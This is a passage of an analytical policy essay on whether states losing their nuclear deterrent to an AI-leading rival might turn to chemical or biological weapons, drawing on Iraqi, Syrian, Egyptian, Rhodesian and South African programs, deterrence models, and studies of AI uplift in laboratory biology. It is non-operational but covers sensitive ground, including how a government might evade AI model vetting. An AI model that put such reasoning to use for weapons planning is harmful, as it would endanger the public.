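The group believes Saddam wanted to work gradually towards a nuclear weapon after sanctions ended, while concentrating on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because of Iran. Biological weapons were not a priority. One Iraqi official thought the people who had worked on them were second-rate and had run an expensive program that failed to produce results.

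### Syria

Syria probably received its first chemical weapons from Egypt shortly before the two countries attacked Israel in 1973. It began producing its own on a large scale in the 1980s. By then Egypt had made peace with Israel and left Syria without its strongest ally. In June 1982 the Israeli air force shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon and destroyed most of Syria's air defences there, with almost no losses of its own.

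Syrian leaders have linked their chemical weapons to Israel's nuclear arsenal several times. In January 2004 President Bashar al-Assad told the *Daily Telegraph* that Syria was entitled to its own deterrent and would not give it up unless Israel gave up its undeclared nuclear weapons. In October 2013 he told the Lebanese newspaper *Al-Akhbar* that the stockpile had been a bargaining chip for Israeli nuclear disarmament.

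These statements are good evidence that Syria used its chemical weapons this way in diplomacy, but weaker evidence of why it built them. The timing suggests that Syria was at least as worried about Israel's air force as about its nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi finds that rivals with stronger conventional forces motivated many such programs, and for Syria both worries were reasons to build chemical weapons.

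Syria built a secret nuclear reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help, which it would also have had less reason to do if chemical weapons had been a satisfactory answer to Israel's arsenal. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, as it had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Syria did not retaliate. No public evidence suggests that it then turned to biological weapons, but the comparison with Iraq is imperfect because Syria already had a chemical arsenal when it lost its reactor, and Iraq barely had one.

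The stockpile did not protect Syria from limited attacks, since Israel struck targets there again in 2013 while Syria still had it. But the stockpile may have made Israel more reluctant to threaten the regime's survival. Israel took the danger seriously enough to keep supplying its citizens with gas masks until 2014.

Assad eventually used his chemical weapons on Syrians. The worst chemical attack of the civil war, on rebel-held suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013, killed hundreds of people, and more than 1,400 according to the United States. President Obama, who had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the CWC and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had taken them out of the country by June 2014, and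 contractors had finished destroying them by the beginning of 2016.

This deal did not change Israel's nuclear arsenal. If that arsenal had been Assad's overriding concern, he would not have surrendered his chemical deterrent against it within weeks. The threat of an American attack in the middle of a civil war was more immediate, and his chemical weapons had brought it on.

Assad did not surrender all his chemical weapons. International investigators found that Syrian forces used nerve gas again in 2017, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and dropped chlorine on several other places. In 2021 the members of the CWC suspended Syria's voting rights. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help inspectors find what remained, with more than a hundred suspected sites to check. Nobody outside the old regime knew how much of its chemical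 arsenal it had kept, even though Syria had joined the CWC eleven years earlier and the treaty has some of the strongest inspection powers in arms control.

### Egypt

Egypt used chemical weapons before Israel had a nuclear weapon. From 1963 to 1967 its aircraft dropped them on villages in Yemen, where Egyptian troops were supporting a republican government against royalist tribes. The attacks probably killed more than a thousand people. The royalists had no air force, no chemical weapons and no gas masks. Egypt already knew about Israel's reactor at Dimona, and its leaders may have seen some connection between chemical weapons and Israel's nuclear program, but Egypt's first documented use of chemical weapons was against guerrillas.

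In Egypt's best-known statement about biological weapons, President Anwar Sadat said in the early 1970s that Egypt had them in its refrigerators and would use them only if Israel used biological weapons first.

Egypt later made the connection with Israel's nuclear weapons official policy in disarmament talks. When the CWC opened for signature in January 1993, Egypt refused to sign until Israel joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has kept to that position since. It has also signed but not ratified the BWC.

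Egypt's refusal to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't show that it has a chemical deterrent. Egypt has been at peace with Israel since 1979 and has never publicly declared a chemical stockpile, and outsiders don't know whether it still has one. Refusing does Egypt little harm and keeps attention on Israel's arsenal, which Egypt has long wanted to discuss as part of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt could get that benefit without having any chemical weapons.

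One piece of evidence on the other side is that Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, knowing that Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. Egypt's chemical weapons may have made this easier to accept. But by then Egypt also had a peace treaty with Israel, American aid and a wish to buy nuclear power stations, and any of these could have been enough reason to ratify.

### Rhodesia

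Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had a white minority government that was losing a guerrilla war in the 1970s. Its poisoning program began in about 1975 and consisted of Robert Symington, an anatomy professor; a few assistants; and the police and army units that distributed the poisons. It targeted guerrillas, who received poisoned supplies through people they trusted. Hundreds of guerrillas died, and probably some civilians.

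The government wanted a cheap way to kill guerrillas it struggled to find, a purpose unrelated to deterrence. The program relied on secrecy because guerrillas who knew about the poison would have refused the supplies.

Secrecy also makes the program's full effects hard to establish. Between 1978 and 1980, Rhodesia had the largest recorded outbreak of human anthrax, with about 10,000 cases and nearly 200 deaths. The cause is still disputed. Some researchers suspect that the government caused the outbreak, while others blame the wartime collapse of veterinary services.

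The program ended with white rule, shortly before Zimbabwe became independent in 1980. Many Rhodesian soldiers then moved to South Africa, bringing the knowledge that poison had been useful. South Africa's government had supported Rhodesia's war and faced a similar one.

### South Africa's two programs

South Africa is the only one of these countries that had nuclear weapons. It had built six by 1989 and kept them secret. It planned to reveal them only if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country. It would then try to frighten the West into helping, first by telling the United States and other Western governments about the weapons in private and, if that failed, by testing one openly.

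South Africa's chemical and biological program, Project Coast, began in 1981. Officials said they feared that Cuban and Angolan troops might use chemical weapons against South African forces in Angola. They also wanted new ways of controlling crowds, five years after police had shot hundreds of protesters in the uprising that began in Soweto. The defence minister, Magnus Malan, approved the program, and Wouter Basson, a young army cardiologist, took charge of it.

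Basson set up companies that looked private but worked for the military. Some of their work was defensive, such as making protective clothing, but one laboratory also supplied poisons for assassinations. In 1989 state agents poisoned and nearly killed Frank Chikane, a clergyman who led the South African Council of Churches. Scientists testified that they had researched a way to reduce the fertility of black South Africans without their knowledge, though they never produced one that worked.

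South Africa's nuclear weapons were useless for such purposes. They were meant to bring the United States into a war in southern Africa, which poison would not have done. The two programs were complements, and there is no sign that doubts about one ever increased spending on the other.

The committee of senior officers that was supposed to supervise Basson met rarely and left most decisions to him. Its members often didn't understand the science, and because of secrecy, hardly anybody else knew enough to ask questions. As a result, the program spent heavily, produced large amounts of illegal drugs for reasons still in dispute, and made some of its managers rich.

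Both programs ended under F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and de Klerk was preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC). He ordered the nuclear weapons dismantled, and engineers finished by mid-1991. He announced this in March 1993. Project Coast closed that year, after South Africa signed the CWC and an internal investigation led de Klerk to remove 23 officers from the armed forces.

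South Africa gave up its nuclear deterrent first and did not expand its biological program to compensate. But de Klerk gave up the weapons because he no longer needed them, and probably also because he did not want an ANC government to inherit them. His choice cannot show what a government would do if a rival took its deterrent away while the threat remained.

Closing Coast was also harder than dismantling the bombs. Engineers could melt down the nuclear material and inspectors could count it, but Basson still had his knowledge and foreign contacts. Britain and the United States were so worried about his trips to Libya that Nelson Mandela's government rehired him in 1995, partly to keep an eye on him. Police arrested him on drug charges in 1997 and found trunks of Coast documents that he was supposed to have destroyed.

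The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid years, held hearings on the program in 1998. It found that Coast had developed poisons for murder and that only Basson had effective knowledge of the whole program. It called the military command grossly negligent for paying for work it neither understood nor tried to understand. The commission also judged most of the science poor. Basson denied wrongdoing, and in 2002 a court acquitted him of all remaining charges, including murder and fraud.

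### Comparing the cases

Of these four countries' weapons programs, only Iraq's biological program gives much support to the idea of substitution, and its weapons were a substitute for a nuclear bomb that Iraq had not yet built. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq and another in Syria, but neither country had a working nuclear deterrent. South Africa, the only one of the four that had nuclear weapons, developed poisons for an unrelated purpose.

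| Program | Nuclear status | Main motive | Intended target | Revealed? | Did it deter? | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, chemical | Seeking nuclear weapons | Iran's larger numbers | Iran and rebels at home, later Israel | Yes | Possibly Israel in 1990, but not the Coalition's attack | Defeat, sanctions and inspections |
| Iraq, biological | Seeking nuclear weapons | Mixed, including a stopgap for the bomb | Israeli and Saudi cities | Hinted at in 1991, admitted in 1995 | No clear sign of it | Defeat, sanctions and inspections |
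| Syria, chemical | None; lost a reactor in 2007 | Israel's air force and nuclear arsenal | Israel, but used on Syrians | Hinted at for years, declared in 2013 | Not limited strikes; possibly a larger war | Threat of American bombing, then Assad's fall |
| Egypt, chemical | None | War in Yemen, later Israel | Yemeni royalists, later Israel | Never officially | Unknown | No confirmed end |
| Rhodesia, chemical and biological | None | Guerrilla war | Guerrillas | No | No, because it was secret | End of white rule |
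| South Africa, chemical and biological | Six nuclear weapons by 1989 | Opponents at home, and fear of gas in Angola | Mainly individual opponents | No | No, because it was secret | End of the Cold War and of white rule |

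## Whether weapons that cannot be controlled can deter

The fourth premise is that the replacement weapon can deter attacks in place of nuclear weapons, or that leaders believe it can. Nobody has shown that Iraq's biological weapons deterred anyone in 1991. Perhaps the arsenal was too small and too secret to be a fair test, or perhaps biological weapons are bad at deterring.

### The parts of control

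A government may control a weapon in some ways but not others. Control over who can order its use matters, as does control over its timing, targets and blowback.

| Weapon | When it acts | Area and victims | Can the owner stop it? | Blowback | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Minutes to hours | Mostly people near the target | No, but it disperses | Usually small | Leaders, or officers they authorise |
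| Non-contagious biological | Days to weeks | Mostly people exposed in the attack | Treatment can limit it | Usually small | Leaders, or officers they authorise |
| Contagious biological | Days to weeks, then as long as it spreads | Anyone, in any country | Only as well as anyone else can | Possibly as bad as the harm to the enemy | Nobody, after release |
| Organism that persists in nature | Possibly for good | Possibly other species as well as people | Probably not | Probably as bad as the harm to the enemy | Nobody, after release |
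| Salted bomb | At once, then for years | Mostly near the explosion and downwind | No, but the radiation decays | Severe if it explodes at home | Leaders, or officers they authorise |
| Automatic retaliation | When sensors report an attack | Depends on the weapon | Only before it fires | Depends on the weapon | A machine or a prearranged plan |

Automatic retaliation is a way of using a weapon, so a state could combine it with any of these weapons. Soviet leaders had less control over who could order a launch because of Perimeter. If Russia used Poseidon, it would have less control over where the contamination went.

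These losses of control affect deterrence differently. Giving up authority can make a threat more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys of the British public suggested. Giving up control over where a weapon does harm and to whom makes the threat bigger but also more painful to carry out, and so easier to doubt.

Biological weapons have harmed the side that used them in war. *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020) describes a Japanese attack on the Chinese city of Changde, apparently with cholera, that made nearly 10,000 of Japan's own soldiers ill and killed 1,700.

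Leaders have also lost control of biological weapons to their own officials. When Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxins, CIA scientists kept a small stockpile, which a congressional investigation exposed in 1975. Koblentz also describes how Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop developing weapons in May 1990. Its director, Kalinin, added a loophole to the order that preserved funding, then withheld the order from the heads of his institutes. Deterrence includes a promise to hold back if the enemy does, and a leader whose officials ignore orders can't make that promise convincingly.

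### Why biological weapons may deter poorly

Koblentz argues that a strategic deterrent needs an assured ability to do unacceptable damage after a surprise attack. Nuclear weapons offer this because their effects are well understood, nothing protects a city from them, and enough of them can survive a first strike. He accepts that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear one, but he doesn't think a state could count on that many deaths.

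One reason is that the effects are slow and hard to predict. A state planning a first strike can reduce this problem by choosing a favourable time and place, but a retaliating state has to accept the existing conditions. The weapon is therefore less dependable as a deterrent than as a means of attack. The state's scientists also cannot find out how well it works without experimenting on large numbers of people.

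Another reason is that people can defend themselves. Masks and filters can prevent exposure, vaccines can protect people beforehand, and the days between infection and illness leave time for treatment. Koblentz adds that these defences need not all be in place. The weapon's owner will be less sure of doing unacceptable damage if it knows its enemy could adopt them.

Defences also make secrecy valuable, and a secret weapon can't deter. Koblentz (2015) points out in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* that the superpowers could show off their nuclear forces during the Cold War because doing so didn't help the other side defend against them. A state that revealed its biological agents would tell its enemy which vaccines and drugs to stockpile, and would admit that it had broken the law. If it kept them secret instead, a single defector could still reveal them.

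North Korea seems to have made this mistake in the late 1960s. It reportedly behaved more aggressively because it thought its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response. The United States didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully. North Korea then became more cautious and reconsidered the weapons' value as a deterrent.

*The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (Biberman, 2021) treats the decision to reveal or conceal genetically engineered weapons as a trade-off between deterrence and surprise. States without nuclear weapons should be the most likely to reveal genetic weapons, and nuclear states the most likely to conceal them, since they already have a deterrent. A lagging nuclear power would want to switch from concealing to revealing when its rival was close to being able to disarm it, which is a bad time to announce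 an illegal weapon.

The political scientist Susan Martin argues that biological weapons could let even small states deter threats to their vital interests, including intervention by great powers. She expects them to affect world politics even more widely than nuclear weapons do, because they are easier to get. Koblentz replies that she infers too much from how many people the weapons could kill, but he accepts that they might deter biological attacks or add something to a state's general ability to deter.

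### Baum's proposal

*Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015), the most detailed recent proposal for biological deterrence, was meant to make the world safer. It starts from studies of nuclear winter. In one scenario, India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons over each other's cities, and the smoke cools the planet enough to put about two billion people at risk of starvation. Baum concluded that the world could safely keep only about 50 nuclear weapons, at a time when it had about 16,000. He then asked what else could deter well enough for nuclear states to give up the rest.

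Baum required that the enemy know about a deterrent, have no good defence even after learning of it, and be unable to destroy it in a first strike. He also required that its effects be mostly local, which ruled out contagious weapons because they could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear winter. Mass vaccination might contain the spread, but then the weapon would no longer deter. Baum thought the most promising candidates for threatening large populations were non-contagious biological weapons and neutron bombs, which are nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation, exploded high enough to avoid starting fires.

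Baum listed many drawbacks himself. The enemy could protect its people, which would favour surprise attacks over retaliation. An attacker might stay anonymous or make the attack look like someone else's. If major powers relied on biological weapons, more states might want them, and governments might use them more readily than nuclear ones. He suggested that a state could announce it had a biological weapon without saying which kind, so that the enemy would not know what to defend against, but he admitted that a vague threat might be less credible. Brett Edwards criticised the proposal in *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015), but he also defended Baum against the impression on Twitter that Baum had recommended these weapons uncritically.

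Furmanski (2015), a doctor and medical historian, made the most practical objections. He argued that alarming casualty estimates usually describe the worst case and often came from people whose careers and budgets depended on the threat. The American program found that field conditions could reduce an attack's effect many times over. In his account, the Chemical Corps, which ran the program, was the only part of the armed forces with much enthusiasm for the weapons.

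He also gave two examples of how well defences can work. In 1976 the United States vaccinated 40 million people against swine flu in three months. After the anthrax letters of 2001, staff at a Senate office building took antibiotics at once and none fell ill. At two postal centres, where nobody recognised the danger at first, seven workers developed inhalational anthrax and two died. No new cases appeared there once everyone who might have been exposed was taking antibiotics.

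These examples are encouraging but small in scale. The letters exposed a limited number of people in known buildings, and treating a whole city would take far more medicine and staff. The 1976 campaign reached less than a fifth of Americans, and officials stopped it after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. Furmanski is more convincing about the weapon's unreliability than about how completely a country could defend itself.

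Baum later wrote in a *Debate Page* on the proposal that replies had given several reasons why non-contagious biological weapons were "not so promising after all". He had rejected contagious ones because they could harm the whole world, but a lagging power's government might, if desperate, want them for that reason.

### A small chance of ruin

Koblentz and Furmanski both expect a deterrent to offer assured damage. A government that feared for its survival might settle for much less. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 by disarming the lagging power and lose 1,000 if the lagging power retaliated with a biological weapon. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the attack is worth

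10 − 1,000*p*

This is zero when *p* is 1 percent. The attacker should hold back if *p* is any higher, so a weapon that failed 98 times out of 100 would still deter.

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND, remarked that nations "may be better deterred by a small risk of utter destruction" than by the certainty of lesser damage (in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts; Wohlstetter, 2010). If he was right, it matters less that biological weapons are unreliable.

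But no intelligence service could estimate the chance of retaliation accurately enough to tell 2 percent, which on these figures would deter the attack, from 0.5 percent, which would not.

The attacker might also doubt that the lagging power would carry out the threat. The chance of retaliation is the chance that the weapon survives and works, multiplied by the chance that someone orders its use. If both are 20 percent, the chance of retaliation is 4 percent and deterrence holds, but if the chance of an order is only 2 percent, the result is 0.4 percent and deterrence fails.

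An attacker would have good reasons to expect that the lagging power's leaders would not order the release of a contagious weapon. A precise strike on nuclear forces might leave most of the lagging power's population alive, and the weapon could kill many of those survivors. The attacker would also have its own nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks, according to the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024).

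Automatic release would remove the doubt about the order, but it would make an accident more likely. The formula assumes that the rival loses nothing by waiting. Suppose the weapon has a 1 percent chance each year of escaping or of being used without permission, and that the rival would lose 1,000 in that case too. Over ten years the chance is nearly 10 percent, and the rival's expected loss from leaving the weapon alone is about 96. A strike that could remove the danger would then be worth making whenever the chance of retaliation was below about 10.6 percent, more than ten times the original threshold. A weapon that looks accident-prone therefore deters less, because the rival also faces a risk if it doesn't strike.

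(A strike might miss the weapon or even release it, which would count against attacking. The rival would have to weigh that against a danger that continued every year.)

Governments have attacked on weaker grounds. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials believed was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Koblentz reports that some in the administration doubted the intelligence and the legal case. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what the administration would say if it spared the plant and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. Sudan could not hit back, so the decision was much easier than a decision to attack a large military power would be. Officials considering such an attack would still face Berger's question, and it would be harder to dismiss if the weapon were contagious.

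A state that owned such a weapon could also be punished for something it had not done. Koblentz warns of *catalytic war*, in which a third party secretly starts a war between two others, for example by staging a biological attack that seems to come from one of them. Pilch and Pomper add that a government might mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, which could lead to nuclear escalation. A state that had announced a biological deterrent would be an obvious suspect in every unusual epidemic.

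The formula also leaves out everyone except the attacker. If the weapon would inflict losses of 10,000 on other countries, the 1 percent threshold stays the same, but those countries would hardly ignore it and might impose sanctions or help the rival find the weapon. Kahn made a similar point about nuclear threats to neutral countries, saying that most of the world's people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

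### The doomsday machine

In a 1960 chapter, excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn took this reasoning to its extreme by imagining a deterrent that could kill everyone on Earth. The United States would build the device for perhaps $10 billion, bury it thousands of feet underground where a first strike could not disarm it, and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, it would set off the device without waiting for a president to decide.

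Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. His hypothetical Doomsday Machine would be terrifying, almost certain to carry out its threat, and fairly inexpensive for a superpower. Kahn rejected it anyway, mainly because any deterrent can fail, and a failure of this one "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He also objected to putting human beings in the computer's place, because a few people would then hold the power of life and death over everyone else. He doubted that any Western government would pay for such a system.

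He also expected that building the machine would provoke the enemy. Many people would regard it as the most provocative act short of an attack, and some would think it worse than one. Kahn imagined a version that would also be triggered by lesser offences, with a published list of everything the Soviet Union must not do. The Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

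Kahn had worried that mentioning the idea might lead some colonel to write an official requirement for it, but to his surprise everyone rejected it. He thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way almost to the point of surrender. Ordinary people seem to have been nearly as wary. Kahn reported that most people preferred a deterrent that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack over one that no attack could destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war. In the simple calculation, 1 percent is also the risk at which deterrence begins to work.

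However, Kahn expected the superpowers not to build the machine mainly because both were fairly satisfied with the world as it was. He worried about a future state that was technically advanced "yet desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". A lagging power that had been satisfied for decades might become desperate within a few years as it watched its deterrent fail. Its leaders might also find a contagious weapon easier to accept than a machine that killed everyone, because the weapon would be less extreme.

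On the other hand, Kahn noticed that officials objected much less to being killed by the enemy's weapons than by their own. They could accept a pact in which each side would destroy the other, but recoiled from a device aimed partly at their own people, as an uncontrollable pathogen would be.

The closest biological counterpart to Kahn's machine may be *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Many immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and their natural enemies might be unable to attack them, so they could spread and persist. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, suggests that a rogue government might want mirror life as "the ultimate fail-deadly deterrent", especially if it could not get more targeted weapons, but calls it too destructive to be useful to most actors. Nobody is known to have made a mirror organism, so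 the danger remains a prediction. In a 2024 *Science* article that the essay quotes, Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

A state that threatened to release such an organism would struggle to prove that it could. It can demonstrate a nuclear weapon by exploding one in a remote place, but it can fully demonstrate an organism that spreads without limit only by letting it spread. The enemy might dismiss the threat as a bluff, or it might believe the threat and attack every laboratory that could be involved, since waiting would be too dangerous.

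### Would a leader in AI be deterred?

Koblentz wrote in 2003 that limiting the damage from a biological attack was realistic for large, advanced states facing less sophisticated enemies. An AI leader facing a lagging power fits that description well. If AI helped the leader design vaccines in days, detect an outbreak early and protect its hospitals, food supply and power stations, the threat of a biological attack might lose most of its deterrent effect.

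If such defences cut the leader's loss from 1,000 to 50, the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack would rise from 1 percent to 20 percent. In the earlier example, with a 4 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss would fall from 40 to 2. That is less than the 10 the leader would gain by attacking, so the weapon would no longer deter the leader.

Defences on that scale would be hard to achieve even for a rich country. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States set out to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. It vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had aimed for. Civilians, unlike soldiers, had to be persuaded to take part. The vaccine already existed, so designing one faster would not have closed the gap.

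Protected buildings depend less on cooperation. Filters and raised indoor air pressure can keep out many kinds of agent without anyone identifying them first. In 2003 Koblentz found that such systems were rare outside the military because they were expensive. If AI made construction as cheap as Pimpale expects it to make interceptors, the leader could install these systems much more widely, although people would still be exposed when they went outside.

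The leader also could not know what it was defending against. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* argues that engineered weapons could take countless forms, and that fast, reliable detection remains a distant goal. Before attacking, the leader would have to trust that its AI had prepared for an agent nobody had seen. A cautious government might not take that risk even if its advisers put the chance of failure at a few percent. Losses among its troops, allies and trading partners in countries with weaker defences would also hurt the leader.

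A contagious weapon might retain some deterrent value against a country that leads in AI, but most of the danger would fall on others. Poorer countries would have to wait for vaccines that the leading country might keep for its own people, as rich countries did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The lagging power's own population would also be badly exposed. The lagging power could vaccinate its people in advance, but a nationwide campaign would be hard to hide and would show the rival what to prepare for.

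If the weapon would hurt the lagging power more than the leader, the leader could work this out too and would find the threat to use it even harder to believe. The lagging power might respond by looking for a weapon that spread faster or lasted longer, to get past the leader's defences. Better defences could therefore discourage most states from building biological weapons while pushing the most determined one towards something closer to Kahn's doomsday machine.

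The lagging power's leaders might still believe in the weapon, since they probably would not know how good their rival's defences were. Their main advisers on the weapon would be the people building it, who, as in Iraq, might not volunteer bad news.

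## Whether a lagging state could build and hide such weapons today

Most states that tried to build biological weapons achieved very little, so their scientists had many failures to conceal. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have run organised programs since 1900.

The fifth premise is that a lagging power could do better than most of these countries and could keep the weapon after acquiring it. The difficulty depends on the weapon, and biological weapons are the hardest. A nuclear state already employs people who could build a salted bomb, and Syria produced chemical weapons in bulk with a far smaller economy than Russia's.

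### Why money and staff were not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, whose work Cross and Carus draw on, blame much of the failure on a lack of *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn through practice or by working beside someone who has it, and can't fully write down. Two biologists can follow the same published method, yet only one may get it to work, without either knowing why.

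The Soviet program had this trouble even with a weapon it had already made. When the government moved production to Kazakhstan after the Sverdlovsk accident, the new plant received written instructions. Ouagrham-Gormley found that the plant also needed experienced staff from the older military sites and still took years to get the process working.

Bad management wasted the skill that programs did have. Iraq gave up its first biological effort because its managers ran it badly, and in South Africa, Basson's supervisors couldn't judge his work. Secrecy made this worse. Security officers divided the work to limit what any one person could betray, so a team stuck on a problem might never learn that another institute had solved it.

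These explanations are persuasive, but they may understate what a frightened government could do. Nuclear weapons also require tacit knowledge and secrecy, yet ten countries have built them. Those countries generally gave the bomb a great deal of money and some of their best scientists, while most biological programs were tiny. Biological programs therefore have a poor record partly because most governments did not want the weapons very much. The Soviet government wanted them enough to fund a huge program, which probably produced working weapons.

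Time is a harder constraint. Iraq took five to eight years to go from reviving its program to filling weapons, depending on the date used for the revival, and the weapons were poor. A lagging power might have only two to five years, the window Pimpale gives.

### A trial with novices

AI might shorten the work if it could supply the missing knowledge. Language models do well on written biology tests, but few researchers have tested whether they help people do laboratory work, and earlier trials involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial.

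Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biological questions switched off. Everyone worked with a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

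The main outcome was the share of people who finished three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so, a difference well within chance.

The AI group did better in smaller ways. About 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have been a slight hindrance or may have more than doubled the success rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn hand skills best by watching someone.

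So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is weak evidence about states, and the age of the models is only one reason. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers that novices didn't know enough to recognise. Trained scientists would catch many of those mistakes and could use the models' other answers, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why experts have gained more from AI in other studies. The trial also gave everyone a working laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A state could easily provide the laboratory, but it would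 then have difficulty turning laboratory work into a weapon that its armed forces could rely on.

### What AI would change for a state

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes assessments that bear more directly on states. A model reaches the lower of its two thresholds if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and governments are among the best resourced of these.

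In September Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Fable 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It had revised its higher threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so the June and September judgments may not use quite the same standard. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2, released in November, below the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

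The safeguards on these models would probably hinder a government less than a lone user. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocks by about 85 percent in August, because the filters were catching harmless questions, but still bars work in fields such as virology that could serve a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran weapons programs behind organisations that looked civilian, and a government today could try to deceive a company's vetting staff in the same way. Its questions would then pass through an American company's computers, which would make the program harder to keep secret.

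Russia could instead wait for the technology to spread. If its open models lag the best models by several years, as Pimpale expects, it would have something like Mythos 5 around the end of the decade, and no American company could deny it access.

Bajema and Zarka (2025) are more sceptical about what this would achieve. For *Revolution or Evolution*, a study funded by the US Defense Department, they spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They conclude that over the next five to ten years AI will make parts of the work more efficient without removing the existing obstacles. They argue that AI helps most where people have already turned the work into data, and that much of building, delivering and controlling a weapon remains physical.

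The study deliberately left out speculative scenarios, and an AI lead large enough to threaten a nuclear deterrent is one. If AI became good enough to disarm Russia, even the second-rate AI Russia had by then might be far better than anything the novices used in 2025. The first and fifth premises are therefore linked, and sceptics who think AI will stay too weak to help much with biological weapons should also doubt that it will soon find every submarine.

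Even very good AI would help with some of the old problems more than others. It could help a small team diagnose a failed experiment and provide expertise the team would otherwise have to recruit. It could not make frightened managers report honestly or remove the need for physical tests, which a Cambridge researcher quoted by Cross and Carus calls "a significant pinch point". A government worried about leaks might value AI most because fewer people would have to know about the work.

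### The states that might try

The U.S. State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) makes findings about Russia, China and North Korea, the powers most likely to lag, and about Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. It makes no finding against Pakistan, which has a sizeable pharmaceutical industry and a stronger rival in India.

BWC members have made a political commitment to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, defensive research and past programs, but it is not legally binding.

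| State | Scientific base | US finding in April 2025 | What the public can see | The government's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Military institutes inherited from the Soviet program | Has an offensive program and is violating the BWC | Building work at a former Soviet weapons centre, and incomplete declarations | The United States has no conclusive evidence |
| North Korea | Small, but able to do genetic engineering by its own account | Has an offensive program and is violating the BWC | Very little, with no declaration since 1990 | Denies having biological weapons |
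| China | A very large biotechnology sector | Past activities raise concerns, and the fate of its old program is unknown | Military toxin research missing from its declarations | Says it complies with the BWC |
| Iran | Capable universities and drug companies | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Two incomplete declarations since 2011 | Has done only "some defensive studies" |

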